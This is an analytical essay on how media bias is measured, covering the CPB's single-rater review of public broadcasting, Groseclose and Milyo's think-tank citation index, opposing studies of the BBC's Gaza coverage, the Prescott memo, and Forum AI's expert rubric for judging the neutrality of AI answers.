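A panel needs at least two raters from each political side to distinguish the effect of a rater's politics from a rater's confusion. In 2004 the chairman of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which distributes federal money to American public television and radio, had one person judge the political balance of four programs. A year later, two professors published an index of media bias that seemed to avoid raters' opinions by counting how often news outlets cited particular think tanks. Critics rejected the first result because it depended on one man's judgment, and the second because they doubted that the count measured bias.

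### One rater for 269 guests

Federal law requires public broadcasters' programs on controversial subjects to be objective and balanced. Since 1992, it has also required the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) to review national programs for both qualities. CPB never settled on a method for measuring either. It abandoned an attempt in 1986, partly because its research found that "no one has yet determined how to measure objectivity and balance properly."

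Kenneth Tomlinson, a Republican who became chairman of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 2003, believed that the PBS program *NOW with Bill Moyers* was unfair to President George W. Bush. He hired a consultant, Fred Mann, on a $20,200 contract. The CPB Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Actions Violating The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967* (November 2005) describes how Mann worked. Mann had spent over 20 years at the National Journalism Center, mostly helping students find jobs, and had written a few magazine articles about elections. The center was an offshoot of a conservative foundation, according to NPR's *CPB Memos Indicate Level of Monitoring* (2005).

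Mann was contracted to assess accuracy, fairness, balance and inflammatory statements, but Tomlinson's spoken instructions were much narrower. He told Mann to list each show's topics, label the guests' views conservative or liberal, and note whether the guests supported the host. On some topics Mann also labeled guests as for or against the administration, Bush, or the Republican congressman Tom DeLay.

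| Program | Episodes | Topics | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOW with Bill Moyers* | 38 | 95 | 164 |
| *The Tavis Smiley Show* | 23 | 42 | 43 |
| *The Diane Rehm Show* | 15 | 28 | 54 |
| *Tucker Carlson: Unfiltered* | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The inspector general's staff took these totals from Mann's raw data and did not reconcile them with his summaries. NPR, which obtained the papers, reported figures for *NOW* in different units. Of 136 segments, 92 were opposed to the administration. Sixty-seven guests were labeled liberal or Democratic, and 23 were labeled conservative. Mann found more liberals than conservatives on all four programs, including the one hosted by Carlson, a conservative.

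### Why was Chuck Hagel a liberal?

Mann drew the most ridicule for labeling Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator from Nebraska, "liberal." Two conservative groups, the Christian Coalition and the Eagle Forum, had scored Hagel's voting record for that year at 100%. On Smiley's show in June 2004, Hagel said that the United States was "still on the edge in Iraq" and needed help from the United Nations and its allies. He added that if it got this help and won Iraqis' trust, "we'll win."

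Mann also labeled Robin Wright, a *Washington Post* reporter, as liberal, citing her view that American intelligence agencies had prepared for the Cold War and had not adapted to terrorism. Reason's *The Fine Art of Political Classification* quotes more examples from the *Los Angeles Times*. Mann listed Bob Barr, a former Republican congressman, as opposed to the administration because Barr said the Patriot Act violated civil liberties. He labeled the radio host Roger Hedgecock "anti-Bush" for saying that the military was underpaid.

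Barr's label is defensible, since he did oppose an administration policy. In labeling Hagel, Mann mistook disagreement with the president for political ideology. But he recorded the two separately for guests on *NOW*, and most of those he called conservative also opposed Bush's policies. A conservative who criticized Bush could therefore count as a conservative on one program and a liberal on another.

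Tomlinson may still have been right about *NOW*. NPR described the program as a mix of point-of-view reporting and Moyers's liberal commentary. NPR had no obvious reason to help Tomlinson, since it carried two of the other programs under review. But counting guests was a poor test of his suspicion, because it left out what Moyers said and didn't distinguish a guest whom the host challenged for ten minutes from one whom the host praised.

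### What the inspector general concluded

The inspector general's staff said twice that they had not tried to validate Mann's labels. They examined how CPB carried out the review and reached no conclusion about whether the programs were biased.

They found that reviewing programs for balance was lawful and that Congress had told CPB to do it. But Tomlinson had signed the contract without the board's authorization, and most board members learned of it from newspapers. CPB had no agreed criteria for balance, and Tomlinson hadn't set any. The staff recommended that CPB write a policy for future reviews together with public broadcasters, so that both would accept the criteria.

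They also found that Tomlinson had planned to use the results to show PBS that *NOW* was unbalanced. When PBS added two programs with conservative hosts or commentators, he dropped the study, and Mann never wrote a final report. Tomlinson, who had left the board by the time the findings came out, rejected the criticism. Next TV's *Tomlinson* quotes him as saying all his actions were "open, lawful" and taken after consulting CPB's lawyers, president or board.

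Agreed criteria would have helped, but a second rater would have helped more. Mann was the only rater, so no agreement score can be calculated. If a Democrat had labeled 50 of the same guests from the same instructions and also called Hagel liberal, the instructions would have been at fault. If the Democrat had called Hagel conservative, Mann's label would have reflected something about Mann. With only Mann's labels, nobody can separate the guests' opinions from his own, and this would be true even if he had been a distinguished editor with no political ties.

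### An index built from think-tank citations

In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), the political scientist Tim Groseclose, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the economist Jeffrey Milyo, of the University of Missouri, tried to measure slant without asking anyone how liberal a text was.

Groseclose and Milyo started with a website's list of 200 think tanks and policy groups. Their assistants searched speeches in Congress from 1993 to 2002 for citations of these groups and recorded the voting score of each member who cited one. The scores came from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal organization that rates members' votes, so a high score means a liberal voting record. Groseclose and Milyo adjusted the scores to make different years and chambers comparable. The average Democrat scored 84.3 and the average Republican 16.1.

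The assistants then counted citations of the same groups in the news coverage of 20 outlets, leaving out editorials, letters and book reviews. They also left out citations that criticized a group or gave it a political label, as in "the conservative Heritage Foundation", to keep only cases in which the speaker treated the group as a disinterested expert.

Finally, a statistical model found the voting score that best matched each outlet's citations. For an outlet or legislator with score *c*, the model sets the probability of citing group *j* at

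exp(aⱼ + bⱼc) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖc)

Here *b* measures how a group's appeal changes as the speaker becomes more liberal, and *a* measures appeal that has nothing to do with ideology, such as a reputation for good research. The sum is over all the groups.

Suppose there are two groups, L and C. Legislators who score 20 cite C four times as often as L, and those who score 80 cite L four times as often as C. In this model the ratio of L to C citations doubles every 15 points, so a legislator who scores 50 cites the two equally. A newspaper that cites L twice as often as C gets a score of 65, because a legislator with that score cites them in the same ratio.

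### Eighteen of twenty outlets to the left

Groseclose and Milyo estimated that the centrist American voter would score 50.1. All but two outlets scored higher.

| Outlet or politician | Score |
|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* (news pages) | 85.1 |
| Average Democrat in Congress | 84.3 |
| Senator Joe Lieberman, Democrat | 74.2 |
| *The New York Times* | 73.7 |
| *CBS Evening News* | 73.7 |
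| NPR's *Morning Edition* | 66.3 |
| *Average of the 20 outlets* | 62.6 |
| *Drudge Report* | 60.4 |
| PBS's *NewsHour* | 55.8 |
| Centrist voter | 50.1 |
| Fox News' *Special Report* | 39.7 |
| *The Washington Times* | 35.4 |
| Average Republican in Congress | 16.1 |

The *Journal*, a business newspaper known for its conservative editorials, scored to the left of the average Democrat, and critics focused their objections on this result. The *Drudge Report*, a website popular with conservatives, also scored left of center. Among the groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which most Americans consider liberal, scored almost exactly centrist at 49.8, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that tries to be politically neutral, scored moderately liberal at 60.4.

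Groseclose and Milyo offered an explanation for each. The *Journal*'s score excludes its editorials, and in a Pew survey more Democrats (29%) than Republicans (23%) said they trusted the paper. Another study, of economic headlines, had ranked it the second most liberal of ten newspapers. The *Drudge Report* mostly links to other outlets' stories, and only five of its 311 citations came from items that Matt Drudge wrote. RAND's more conservative scholars tend to work on military studies, some of them classified, so legislators and reporters mostly cite its domestic research.

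The ACLU had opposed a campaign finance bill that many Republicans also opposed, and they cited it as an ally. One of them, Senator Mitch McConnell, accounted for more than an eighth of its citations in Congress. Removing the ACLU from the data barely changed the outlets' scores, but the anomaly shows that politicians who cite a group may agree with it on little beyond a single bill.

### How repeatable is the count?

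Another team using the same list of groups, archives and rules should get nearly the same totals. Its assistants would have to decide whether a senator was citing a group or criticizing it, but only a small share of citations were excluded as criticism.

Groseclose and Milyo worried about this judgment, so they hired supporters of Al Gore to code about half the data and supporters of George W. Bush to code the rest. This was a sensible precaution against a one-sided count, and one that Tomlinson didn't take with Mann. But it doesn't measure reliability, because the two groups coded different halves and the article gives no agreement score. The argument that other coders would get the same results depends on how little the task leaves to opinion.

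Groseclose and Milyo also published 18 alternative versions of the calculation, and the *Journal*'s strangely liberal score stayed between 82.1 and 87.2 in all of them. Other outlets' scores varied more. When Groseclose and Milyo counted sentences instead of citations, *The Washington Times* rose from 35.4 to 48.0 and ABC's *Good Morning America* fell from 56.1 to 45.4, which made the conservative newspaper look more liberal than the morning show. They reasonably rejected this version because a few long quotations dominated it. Their other objection, that it contradicted common wisdom, is weaker because the *Journal*'s score in the version they kept did too.

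### What does a citation mean?

The model treats a citation by a reporter as evidence of the same thing as a citation by a politician. The law professor Orin Kerr disputed this in *Why Do Politicians Cite Think Tanks?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He argued that politicians cite think tanks to persuade, while journalists cite them to inform readers and to cover a reasonable range of views. Groseclose replied on the same blog, in *My Response to Prof. Kerr’s Reply to My Response*, that the results were consistent with this. Washington reporters vote about 93 to 7 for Democrats, he argued, so if they wrote only to persuade, their work would sound like a speech by the representative for Berkeley, California. This is a fair argument that reporters do more than advocate, but it doesn't support the assumption that reporters and politicians choose their sources in the same way.

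The political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2012) developed the objection in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, a review of Groseclose's later book. He pointed out that reporters often need a specialist to explain a policy and that journalistic norms don't always require an opposing quote. If more of the recognized specialists work at left-of-center institutions, reporters will cite those institutions more than politicians do, and the index will record a liberal slant.

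Groseclose and Milyo's own counts show how differently the two professions use these groups.

| Group | Average score of legislators citing it | Citations in Congress | Citations by the 20 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 60.2 | 45 | 403 |
| NAACP (civil rights) | 75.4 | 134 | 559 |
| Brookings Institution | 53.3 | 320 | 1,392 |
| Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | 88.3 | 224 | 115 |
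| Heritage Foundation | 20.0 | 369 | 288 |
| National Taxpayers Union | 34.3 | 566 | 63 |

Reporters and legislators may cite different groups partly because they deal with different subjects. It is natural for reporters covering a war to call the Council on Foreign Relations, and for legislators arguing about a spending bill to mention the National Taxpayers Union, which also grades members of Congress on their votes. The table doesn't support all of Nyhan's case, however. He names the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities as a liberal group whose experts reporters might consult, but the outlets cited it about half as often as Congress did.

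In the model, *a* represents the part of a group's appeal that is unrelated to ideology. But each group has the same *a* for legislators and reporters, so any extra appeal to reporters alone is counted as ideology. In the two-group example, a centrist newspaper would cite L and C equally. If L's experts got twice as many citations because they returned calls faster, the newspaper's score would rise from 50 to 65 with no change in its politics. That 15-point shift is larger than the 12.5-point gap the study found between the average outlet and the centrist voter.

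Groseclose and Milyo replied that such an error could go in either direction. If reporters cared more about quality than politicians did, and the conservative groups did better research, the index would make the media look too conservative. They also tested for quality by checking whether a group was closed to public membership, whether its staff had titles such as "fellow" or "economist", and whether its headquarters were away from K Street, Washington's lobbying district. Adding these measures moved the average score by no more than three points. Nyhan considered them poor measures of expertise, because the ones based on titles and membership put the Family Research Council, a conservative advocacy group, in the same category as RAND. So expertise itself could still have a large effect, even though the test rules out a large effect from these traits.

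Marketing could have a similar effect. Nyhan noted that the Heritage Foundation concentrates on influencing legislators. If it succeeds, Congress will cite it more than reporters do, and the media will score as more liberal on the index.

Groseclose replied that a different method gave similar results. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro had measured newspapers' use of phrases that distinguished one party's speeches from the other's, such as "death tax" for the estate tax. Six outlets appeared in both studies, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.36. Groseclose argued that the phrase study had probably included some of the *Journal*'s opinion articles by mistake, and without the *Journal* the correlation was 0.94. But Nyhan showed that leaving out *The Washington Times* instead made the correlation −0.90. Six outlets are too few for the comparison to confirm or refute the index.

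Repeating the count would not settle any of this, because a repeatable procedure can still measure the wrong thing. A second team could get the same score of 85 for the *Journal* and still not know whether the paper's reporters favored liberals or needed different experts from the ones politicians like to quote. A company that counted the think tanks its chatbot cites would face the same problem.

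### Four months of *The Wall Street Journal*

The outlets' scores also came from different periods. The *CBS Evening News* data covered more than 13 years and the *New York Times* data ten months. A spokesperson for Dow Jones, the *Journal*'s parent company, complained that the newspaper's score rested on "exactly FOUR MONTHS in 2002". Groseclose and Milyo had chosen each period to yield at least 300 citations, and newspapers reach that number much faster than television shows. That many citations is enough for a reasonably precise estimate, but the estimate applies only to a newspaper's coverage in the months sampled.

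The period sampled affects a newspaper's score because the news changes. Nyhan observed that several newspapers' data came mostly from the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A story from that time about the treatment of prisoners might quote a Bush administration official and, for balance, Amnesty International. The index counts Amnesty as a left-leaning citation but excludes the official, who doesn't belong to a think tank. A reporter could therefore get a liberal score by quoting both sides.

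Groseclose and Milyo had a partial defense, because they compared outlets with Congress. If events make liberal groups more credible, moderate legislators should cite them more too, and the standard will move with the news. But this works only if both sets of citations come from the same period, and they compared four months of the *Journal* with ten years of speeches. According to Nyhan, the political scientist John Gasper re-examined the index in 2011 and found that outlets' positions were not stable over time. Some outlets may really have changed, but the scores would also shift if they partly reflected the topics of the day.

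### Left of what?

To find the center, Groseclose and Milyo averaged the voting scores of Congress from 1995 to 1999. They weighted senators by their states' populations and added imaginary, very liberal members for Washington, DC, which has no voting representation. They also tried a more liberal midpoint of 54.0, based on Congress from 1975 to 1994. Eighteen of the 20 outlets were still left of center, although *Special Report* dropped from fifth most centrist to fifteenth. Half the outlets would be right of center only if the midpoint were about 65, so a small error in the midpoint can't explain the main result.

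The harder question is whether the middle of Congress is a standard of fairness at all. The statistician Andrew Gelman was otherwise friendly to the work, but he objected that "bias" implies a departure from the truth or an unbiased position, and he didn't think the index measured that (Gelman 2007, *Measuring media*). Nyhan added that the political center moves. Under this standard, a newspaper would have to change its sources after a major congressional election to remain unbiased.

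Groseclose and Milyo called this a dispute about words. They said their definition had nothing to do with honesty or accuracy, and invited readers who disliked "bias" to substitute "slant". That is a good answer as long as the claim is relative, such as that the *Times*'s citations resemble Lieberman's more than a centrist senator's. But Groseclose's 2011 book, *Left Turn*, went much further. According to *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias* (Gelman, 2011), it concluded that without media bias the average voter would score about 25, halfway between the actual center and the conservative end of the scale.

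A footnote in the original article shows that a journalist without this kind of slant can still be far from impartial. Groseclose and Milyo imagine that most facts favor free trade, but that liberals and moderates in Congress are convinced it is harmful and mostly cite its problems. By their definition, an unbiased journalist would also have to report more facts against free trade than for it.

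## Opposing studies of the BBC's coverage of the Gaza war

Groseclose and Milyo openly used the middle of Congress as their standard of fairness, so critics could dispute it. Two studies of the BBC's coverage of the war in Gaza also depend on a standard, but their numbers make it harder to see. The two teams examined overlapping material and reached opposite verdicts.

The war began on October 7, 2023, when gunmen led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza, where the health ministry had counted nearly 42,000 deaths a year later. In September 2024 the lawyer Trevor Asserson published a report accusing the BBC of bias against Israel. In June 2025 the Centre for Media Monitoring (CfMM), a British group that tracks news coverage of Muslims, found that the BBC was biased against Palestinians, according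 to Middle East Eye's *BBC coverage of Israel's war on Gaza 'systematically biased against Palestinians'*.

### Who made the studies and what they counted

Asserson sponsored and led the first study, according to Globes' *Study calls out BBC for anti-Israel bias*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the idea came from a client who was angry about the BBC's reporting of an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital and knew that Asserson had examined the BBC's coverage of Israel decades earlier. Parks (2024), in *The BBC breached editorial guidelines over 1,500 times in Israel-Hamas conflict*, says the team had about 20 lawyers and 20 data scientists. They transcribed podcasts, watched broadcasts and translated material from BBC Arabic. The study combined a legal analysis, which looked for breaches of the BBC's editorial guidelines, with an AI analysis. ChatGPT rated which side each of about 1,500 items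 was sympathetic to, according to Coconote's *Assessment of BBC Impartiality Methods* (2025), a summary of an interview with the team.

The Muslim Council of Britain set up the Centre for Media Monitoring (CfMM) in 2018, and Middle East Eye describes the centre as now independent of the Council. In *written evidence (FOJ0075)* to a parliamentary inquiry, CfMM says that experts in corpus linguistics, the study of language in large collections of text, helped develop its methods.

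| | Asserson report | CfMM report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 7, 2023 to February 7, 2024 | Mainly the year from October 7, 2023 |
| Material | About 9 million words in English and Arabic, from articles, television, podcasts and social media | More than 35,000 articles and broadcast segments |
| What the team counted | Breaches of BBC guidelines, labels for Hamas, sympathy for each side | Coverage per death, emotive words, reports that don't name the attacker |
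| Headline numbers | 1,553 alleged breaches; Hamas labeled terrorist in 409 of 12,459 mentions | Israeli deaths got 33 times as much coverage per death in articles, and 19 times as much on TV and radio |
| Verdict | Biased against Israel | Biased against Palestinians |

Both sponsors came to the subject with a view. Asserson told Israel Hayom (2024) that the report was part of a "media battle" against distortion, and CfMM exists because a Muslim organization thought the press treated Muslims badly. Their views are no reason to dismiss their counts, which other people can check, but they do make the sponsors' choice of what to count more important.

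### Equal coverage for each side or for each death

According to CfMM's best-known figures, which The Media Leader reports, Israeli deaths got 33 times as much coverage per death as Palestinian deaths in BBC articles, and 19 times as much on television and radio. By the end of the year that CfMM studied, about 35 people had died in Gaza for every person killed in the attack on Israel. In total, Palestinian deaths therefore got about 1.1 times as much coverage as Israeli deaths in articles (35 ÷ 33) and about 1.8 times as much on television and radio (35 ÷ 19).

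Two editors could therefore accept the same counts and reach different verdicts. An editor who thinks a fair broadcaster gives each side's dead the same total attention would find the BBC's articles close to perfect and its broadcasts tilted toward the Palestinians, while one who thinks every death deserves the same attention would find both the articles and the broadcasts severely biased toward Israel.

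CfMM takes the second view. Middle East Eye's *War on Gaza* explains that CfMM also objected to the BBC profiling roughly equal numbers of Israeli and Palestinian victims, because many more Palestinians had died. Under the first view, equal numbers of profiles would suggest balance.

The per-death ratio also depends on the period studied and on which deaths are counted. Suppose a broadcaster always gave the two sides' deaths equal total coverage. Its ratio would have been about 23 to 1 in Israel's favor after the four months Asserson studied, when the health ministry had counted nearly 28,000 deaths. It would have been about 35 to 1 after CfMM's full year, although the broadcaster had not changed its behavior. The ministry's count also includes fighters. If a third of the dead were fighters and an analyst left them out, CfMM's ratio of 33 to 1 would drop to about 22 to 1.

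Neither standard is convincing when applied strictly. News coverage rarely grows in proportion to deaths, and a surprise attack that kills 1,200 people in a day will get more attention per death than the tenth month of a bombing campaign, whoever the victims are. So some of the 33-fold difference in coverage per death would appear even at a broadcaster with no sympathy for either side. But a broadcaster that gave Gaza's dead only as much total coverage as Israel's would hide the scale of the war from its audience.

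Asserson's sympathy analysis has the opposite problem. An uneven split of sympathy shows bias only if fair coverage would have split it evenly. Most of the killing and destruction in those four months took place in Gaza, so accurate daily reports would tend to make readers feel for Palestinians more often. To even out the ratings, the BBC would have had to run more stories about Israeli suffering or report deaths in Gaza more coldly. *BBC, bias and Gaza* (Freedman, 2024) includes this argument in its objection to the report, which it calls completely at odds with the realities of the war.

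Freedman also quotes the report's claim that ChatGPT is free of human subjective judgment. One advantage of a model is that it can apply the same question to 1,500 items without fatigue or annoyance. But the researchers chose the question, and the assumption that impartiality requires equal sympathy was theirs.

### Counting labels and breaches

The Jerusalem Post's *BBC breaches its own editorial guidelines 1,500 times over Israel-Hamas War* reports that Asserson's team found Hamas described as a terrorist organization in 409 of 12,459 mentions, or about 3%. The BBC had said that it would use this description where possible. Globes reports that the BBC used the fuller phrase "proscribed terrorist organization" in 7.7% of cases. The two percentages can't be shares of the same mentions, because every use of the fuller phrase also describes Hamas as a terrorist organization, so the first percentage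 would have to be at least as high as the second.

The result depends heavily on whether the analyst counts mentions or articles. An article that names Hamas ten times and explains once that Britain bans it as a terrorist organization scores 10% by mentions and 100% by articles. Few editors would repeat that explanation in every sentence, so a low share of mentions is weak evidence that the BBC hid Hamas's status. A low share of articles would be much stronger evidence.

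Israel Hayom reports that the 1,553 alleged breaches cover impartiality, accuracy, fairness, truth-telling and the public interest. That is about one for every 5,800 words. Some may be errors of fact, which count against the BBC under any standard. But the total is useful as a measure of bias only if the lawyers searched equally hard for breaches that harmed Palestinians. Lawyers are trained to build a case, and even an accurate list of one side's grievances may be little evidence of how balanced the coverage was.

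### The same sentences, coded by both sides

The two sets of categories can produce opposite verdicts on a single sentence. Here is an invented one:

> Hamas gunmen massacred families in their homes near the Gaza border.

*BBC Gives Israeli Deaths 33 Times More Coverage, New Study Reveals* (Williamson, 2025) reports that CfMM counted emotive words and found "massacre" used 18 times more often for Israeli deaths than for Palestinian ones, and "murder" used 220 times for Israeli deaths and once for Palestinian ones. The invented sentence would add to CfMM's evidence that the BBC favors Israel, but it would also add to Asserson's evidence that the BBC is against Israel, because Asserson counted mentions of Hamas without the word "terrorist".

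Another invented sentence has the same effect in reverse:

> A six-year-old girl and her parents died after a strike on their apartment building in Gaza City.

A sympathy rating would almost certainly class this as sympathetic to the Palestinians, and Asserson's lawyers might add that it doesn't mention any military target. CfMM would object that it doesn't identify who launched the strike, which CfMM treats as protecting Israel.

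Each team could defend its reading. "Murder" implies a deliberate and unlawful killing. Someone who believes that Hamas set out to kill civilians and Israel aimed at fighters will expect the BBC to use the word unequally, while someone who believes that Israel knowingly killed civilians on a huge scale will see 220 against 1 as a scandal. Counting words can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the war itself. The students in the 1985 experiment on television news had a similar disagreement.

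Better wording can sometimes satisfy both sides. "An Israeli strike, which the army said was aimed at a Hamas commander, killed a six-year-old girl and her parents" names the attacker and includes Israel's explanation. This works when the complaint is about a missing fact, but less well when it is about the total amount of coverage, because time given to one story is not available for another.

More raters on each team would not have helped. Suppose two of Asserson's researchers and two of CfMM's read the same 100 stories. Asserson's pair mark 80 as biased against Israel, CfMM's pair mark the same 80 as biased against Palestinians, and all four find no bias in the other 20. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 within each pair, which means perfect agreement, but −0.24 between one researcher from each pair, which is worse than chance. Either team could truthfully publish its perfect score, but the score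 would not help show that its standard was right.

### The replies

In response to Asserson's report, the BBC told *The Telegraph* that it didn't think coverage could be assessed "solely by counting particular words divorced from context". Weeks later it called the use of AI to measure impartiality in this way "unreliable and unproven", according to *Deadline*. In November 2025, MPs asked the BBC board member Robbie Gibb about CfMM's report, and he said that some AI-assisted research was not well regarded, *The Jewish Chronicle* (2025) reports.

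The BBC's point about context is sound and applies to both studies. It would be more persuasive if the BBC had offered a better measure. When the BBC's own journalists rated AI assistants, they had no published standard for what counted as a significant impartiality issue.

The outside critics mostly attacked the report whose verdict they disliked. David Collier (2025), a pro-Israel blogger, called CfMM's 33-times figure misleading. A year earlier he had responded to Asserson's 1,553 breaches with "No doubt now." Freedman, a co-founder of the Media Reform Coalition, which campaigns on media ownership and standards, faulted Asserson's AI analysis and said that academic studies contradicted its conclusion. Critics with a stake in the answer can still find real faults, but a reader who followed only one of them would learn to distrust only the other side's counts.

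A study reported in Middle East Monitor's *BBC presenters put Israel’s case in 252 interviews* (2026) found that presenters put the Palestinian case in only 15, compared with 252 for Israel's. The meaning of this difference depends on who the guests were, because presenters often challenge a guest with the other side's arguments. If most of the 252 interviews were with critics of Israel, the tally could mean that those critics got plenty of airtime, that presenters challenged them unusually hard, or both. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to know the share of each side's interviews in which presenters challenged the guest.

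### The Prescott memo

Asserson and CfMM were both outside the BBC and had different aims. A better test of how reliably experts judge impartiality is a dispute among experienced editors who worked for the same organization under the same written guidelines and had read the same papers.

Michael Prescott, a former political journalist, spent three years as an outside adviser to the committee that oversees the BBC's editorial standards. After leaving in 2025, he sent the board a memo about faults he thought the BBC was not dealing with. *The Daily Telegraph* published its contents between November 3 and 6, according to DW, and within days the director general and the head of news had resigned. The memo's subjects included BBC Arabic's reporting on Gaza and an edition of the documentary program *Panorama* about Donald Trump. It drew heavily on reviews the committee had commissioned from David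 Grossman, a former BBC reporter.

Two internal BBC reviews of BBC Arabic had already reached different conclusions. In July 2024 a senior editor from the World Service, which includes BBC Arabic, reviewed BBC Arabic's coverage and found no "red flags", The Jerusalem Post reports. The committee then asked Grossman to look again. Grossman compared 535 articles from the English website with 523 from the Arabic one, all published between May and October 2024, and found 19 stories about the Israeli hostages in English and none in Arabic.

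That gap is far too large to be chance. It is hard to think of a definition of impartiality that allows a news service to publish nothing about the hostages in a sample covering five months of the war. An editor could argue that Arabic-speaking readers want different stories, and it would be strange to require an exact match with the English site. But this result is so extreme that the choice of standard hardly matters, so a simple count is enough to judge this part of the coverage.

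The memo's examples also included a rocket strike that killed 12 children and teenagers in Majdal Shams, in the Israeli-occupied Golan Heights, in July 2024. Jewish News' *SPECIAL REPORT* compares the English and Arabic versions of the story. Prescott concluded that BBC Arabic had designed its treatment to minimize Israeli suffering. That is a claim about motive, which the text alone can't prove, although anyone can check whether a story mentions the children's deaths.

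### Two advisers who read the same papers

Prescott and another former adviser, Caroline Daniel, gave evidence to MPs on November 24, 2025. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) shows that both had long careers in newspapers, had sat through the same meetings, and said that discussions were open and respectful. Prescott said that most decisions were unanimous, but not those about how to respond to Grossman's reports.

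Prescott believed that each fault at the BBC had a systemic cause and that managers denied problems or merely moved editors around. Daniel found the BBC actively engaged and willing to act. Rupa Huq, an MP, remarked on how different their conclusions were given their similar backgrounds.

Part of the disagreement was over how to read one report. Grossman's review of the BBC's coverage of the 2024 US election called it "generally excellent" and then listed specific failures. Managers relied on the praise, but Prescott thought Grossman was being polite. He told MPs that he had deliberately left the praise out of his memo because the memo was a call to action. The memo is therefore useful as a list of faults but can't show how common they were. It quoted a BBC complaint about critics "cherry-picking a handful of examples", which Prescott took as defensiveness, according to Nation.Cymru. The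 complaint was a fair point about method, even if the BBC also used it to avoid answering.

The *Panorama* program again raised the question of equal or proportionate treatment. Prescott wanted both presidential candidates to face the same kind of scrutiny, and had expected the BBC to be just as hard on Kamala Harris the following week. His critics wanted scrutiny to match what each candidate had done. Another MP, Cameron Thomas, pointed out that Harris had played no part in the attack on the US Capitol, and asked what a matching program would look like. Prescott answered that it would examine her record, appeal and plans. Prospect sided with the BBC's deputy head of news, who had rejected Prescott's idea of due impartiality.

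### What the BBC accepted and what it rejected

The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, replied in *BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*, published by BBC News. He said executives had fully accepted the committee's research on several stories, including the reporting of an International Court of Justice order and of casualty figures in Gaza. He also acknowledged underlying problems at BBC Arabic, which had since been restructured. But he called the memo a "personal account" that left out much of what the committee had discussed and done, and denied that the BBC had buried anything.

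Peter Johnston, the BBC's director of editorial complaints and reviews, later reported on the complaints. Particle.news' *BBC Orders Full Review of Middle East Coverage After Gaza Reporting Errors* lists the errors, including a false claim about a genocide finding by the court, a *Newsnight* question based on a wrong figure about 14,000 babies, and a television item that wrongly blamed Israeli forces for mass graves.

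Most of these are errors that a second editor, whatever their politics, could check against a record. For example, the court's January 2024 order said that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, not that it was plausible that Israel was committing genocide. The BBC conceded much less on pattern and proportion, for which there is no such record.

Middle East Eye's *Why Michael Prescott's BBC memo was misguided on Israel-Palestine* disputed even one of the factual items, the memo's account of the mass graves. It also criticized the memo for omissions of its own, such as Israel's refusal to let foreign journalists into Gaza. Listing the BBC's omissions requires a judgment about what a complete story would contain, and the BBC had to make the same kind of judgment when it wrote the stories.

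The Trump edit shows that a verdict can change even when the judge and the material stay the same. *Panorama* had joined parts of Trump's speech of January 6, 2021. The standards committee discussed the edit in January and May 2025, and managers did not accept there was a problem. In November, after the leak and more than 500 complaints, Shah apologized and agreed that the edit gave the impression of a direct call for violent action. Krippendorff would call this a failure of stability. No new footage had appeared since the earlier discussions, though the BBC may have thought harder the second time.

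### A new review without findings so far

The BBC changed the standards committee in December 2025. Shah no longer chairs it, and the head of news is no longer a member, according to BBC News' *BBC overhauls editorial committee after Trump speech row*. Katz (2026) reports in *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage* that on December 2, 2026, nearly 21 months after first announcing an independent review of its Israeli-Palestinian coverage, the BBC named the former senior civil servant Jonathan Stephens as chair of the five-member panel. The review should take about a year and end in a published report, according to ynet's *על רקע טענות להטיה משני הצדדים* (2026).

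The panel will look at output, including BBC Arabic, from just before the October 7 attack until October 2025, which covers the full periods of both the Asserson and CfMM studies. The panel will also study audiences' views, consider complaints, hear from BBC journalists and outside groups, and commission experts where necessary, according to Sugarman (2026), in *BBC confirms launch of independent review into its Israeli-Palestinian conflict output*.

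An earlier BBC review of the same subject offers a useful model. Its content analysis, *The BBC's reporting of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (Downey, Deacon and colleagues, 2008), left the verdict on impartiality to a separate panel, which makes it easier to tell the counts from the judgments. The new panel could also ask researchers to report each count under more than one standard, so that readers can see which findings hold under all of them, as the finding about missing hostage stories probably would. Where the findings depend on the standard, the panel will have to decide whether 35 deaths in Gaza should get 35 times the coverage of one death in Israel, the same coverage, or something in between.

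## Forum AI's expert panel and its written rules for neutrality

Forum AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, wrote down its standard for neutrality before it started rating, whereas the BBC's reviewers have yet to choose one. Forum AI's experts follow a flowchart to judge AI answers about politics. When two of them judged the same answers separately, their agreement on neutrality, measured by alpha, was 0.72, compared with about 0.40 for the trained students who rated biased news sentences. Part of that difference probably comes from the experts sharing a rulebook rather than seeing the same faults.

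Campbell Brown, a former television anchor and head of news at Meta, co-founded Forum AI in 2025 with Robbie Goldfarb, also formerly of Meta. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Forum AI charges AI companies a monthly fee for evaluations and offers them training data. Its experts include Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former House speaker. Some experts receive pay and others hold equity. Perplexity's venture fund is an investor. Brown argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own models, which is fair, but those companies are also Forum AI's natural customers.

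### From interviews to an AI grader

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describe the method. Andrew Hall, who helped run the survey of 10,007 Americans about slant, co-wrote both papers.

Forum AI starts by interviewing senior journalists, policy experts and former intelligence officials, who look at real AI answers and explain what they notice and why it matters. A small group inside the company turns the transcripts into draft rules, each with examples of answers that pass and fail. Subject specialists then test the rules on more answers. Where they disagree, the company rewrites the rules and repeats the test until agreement stops improving. For one task, sorting cited sources into six types, this raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.82.

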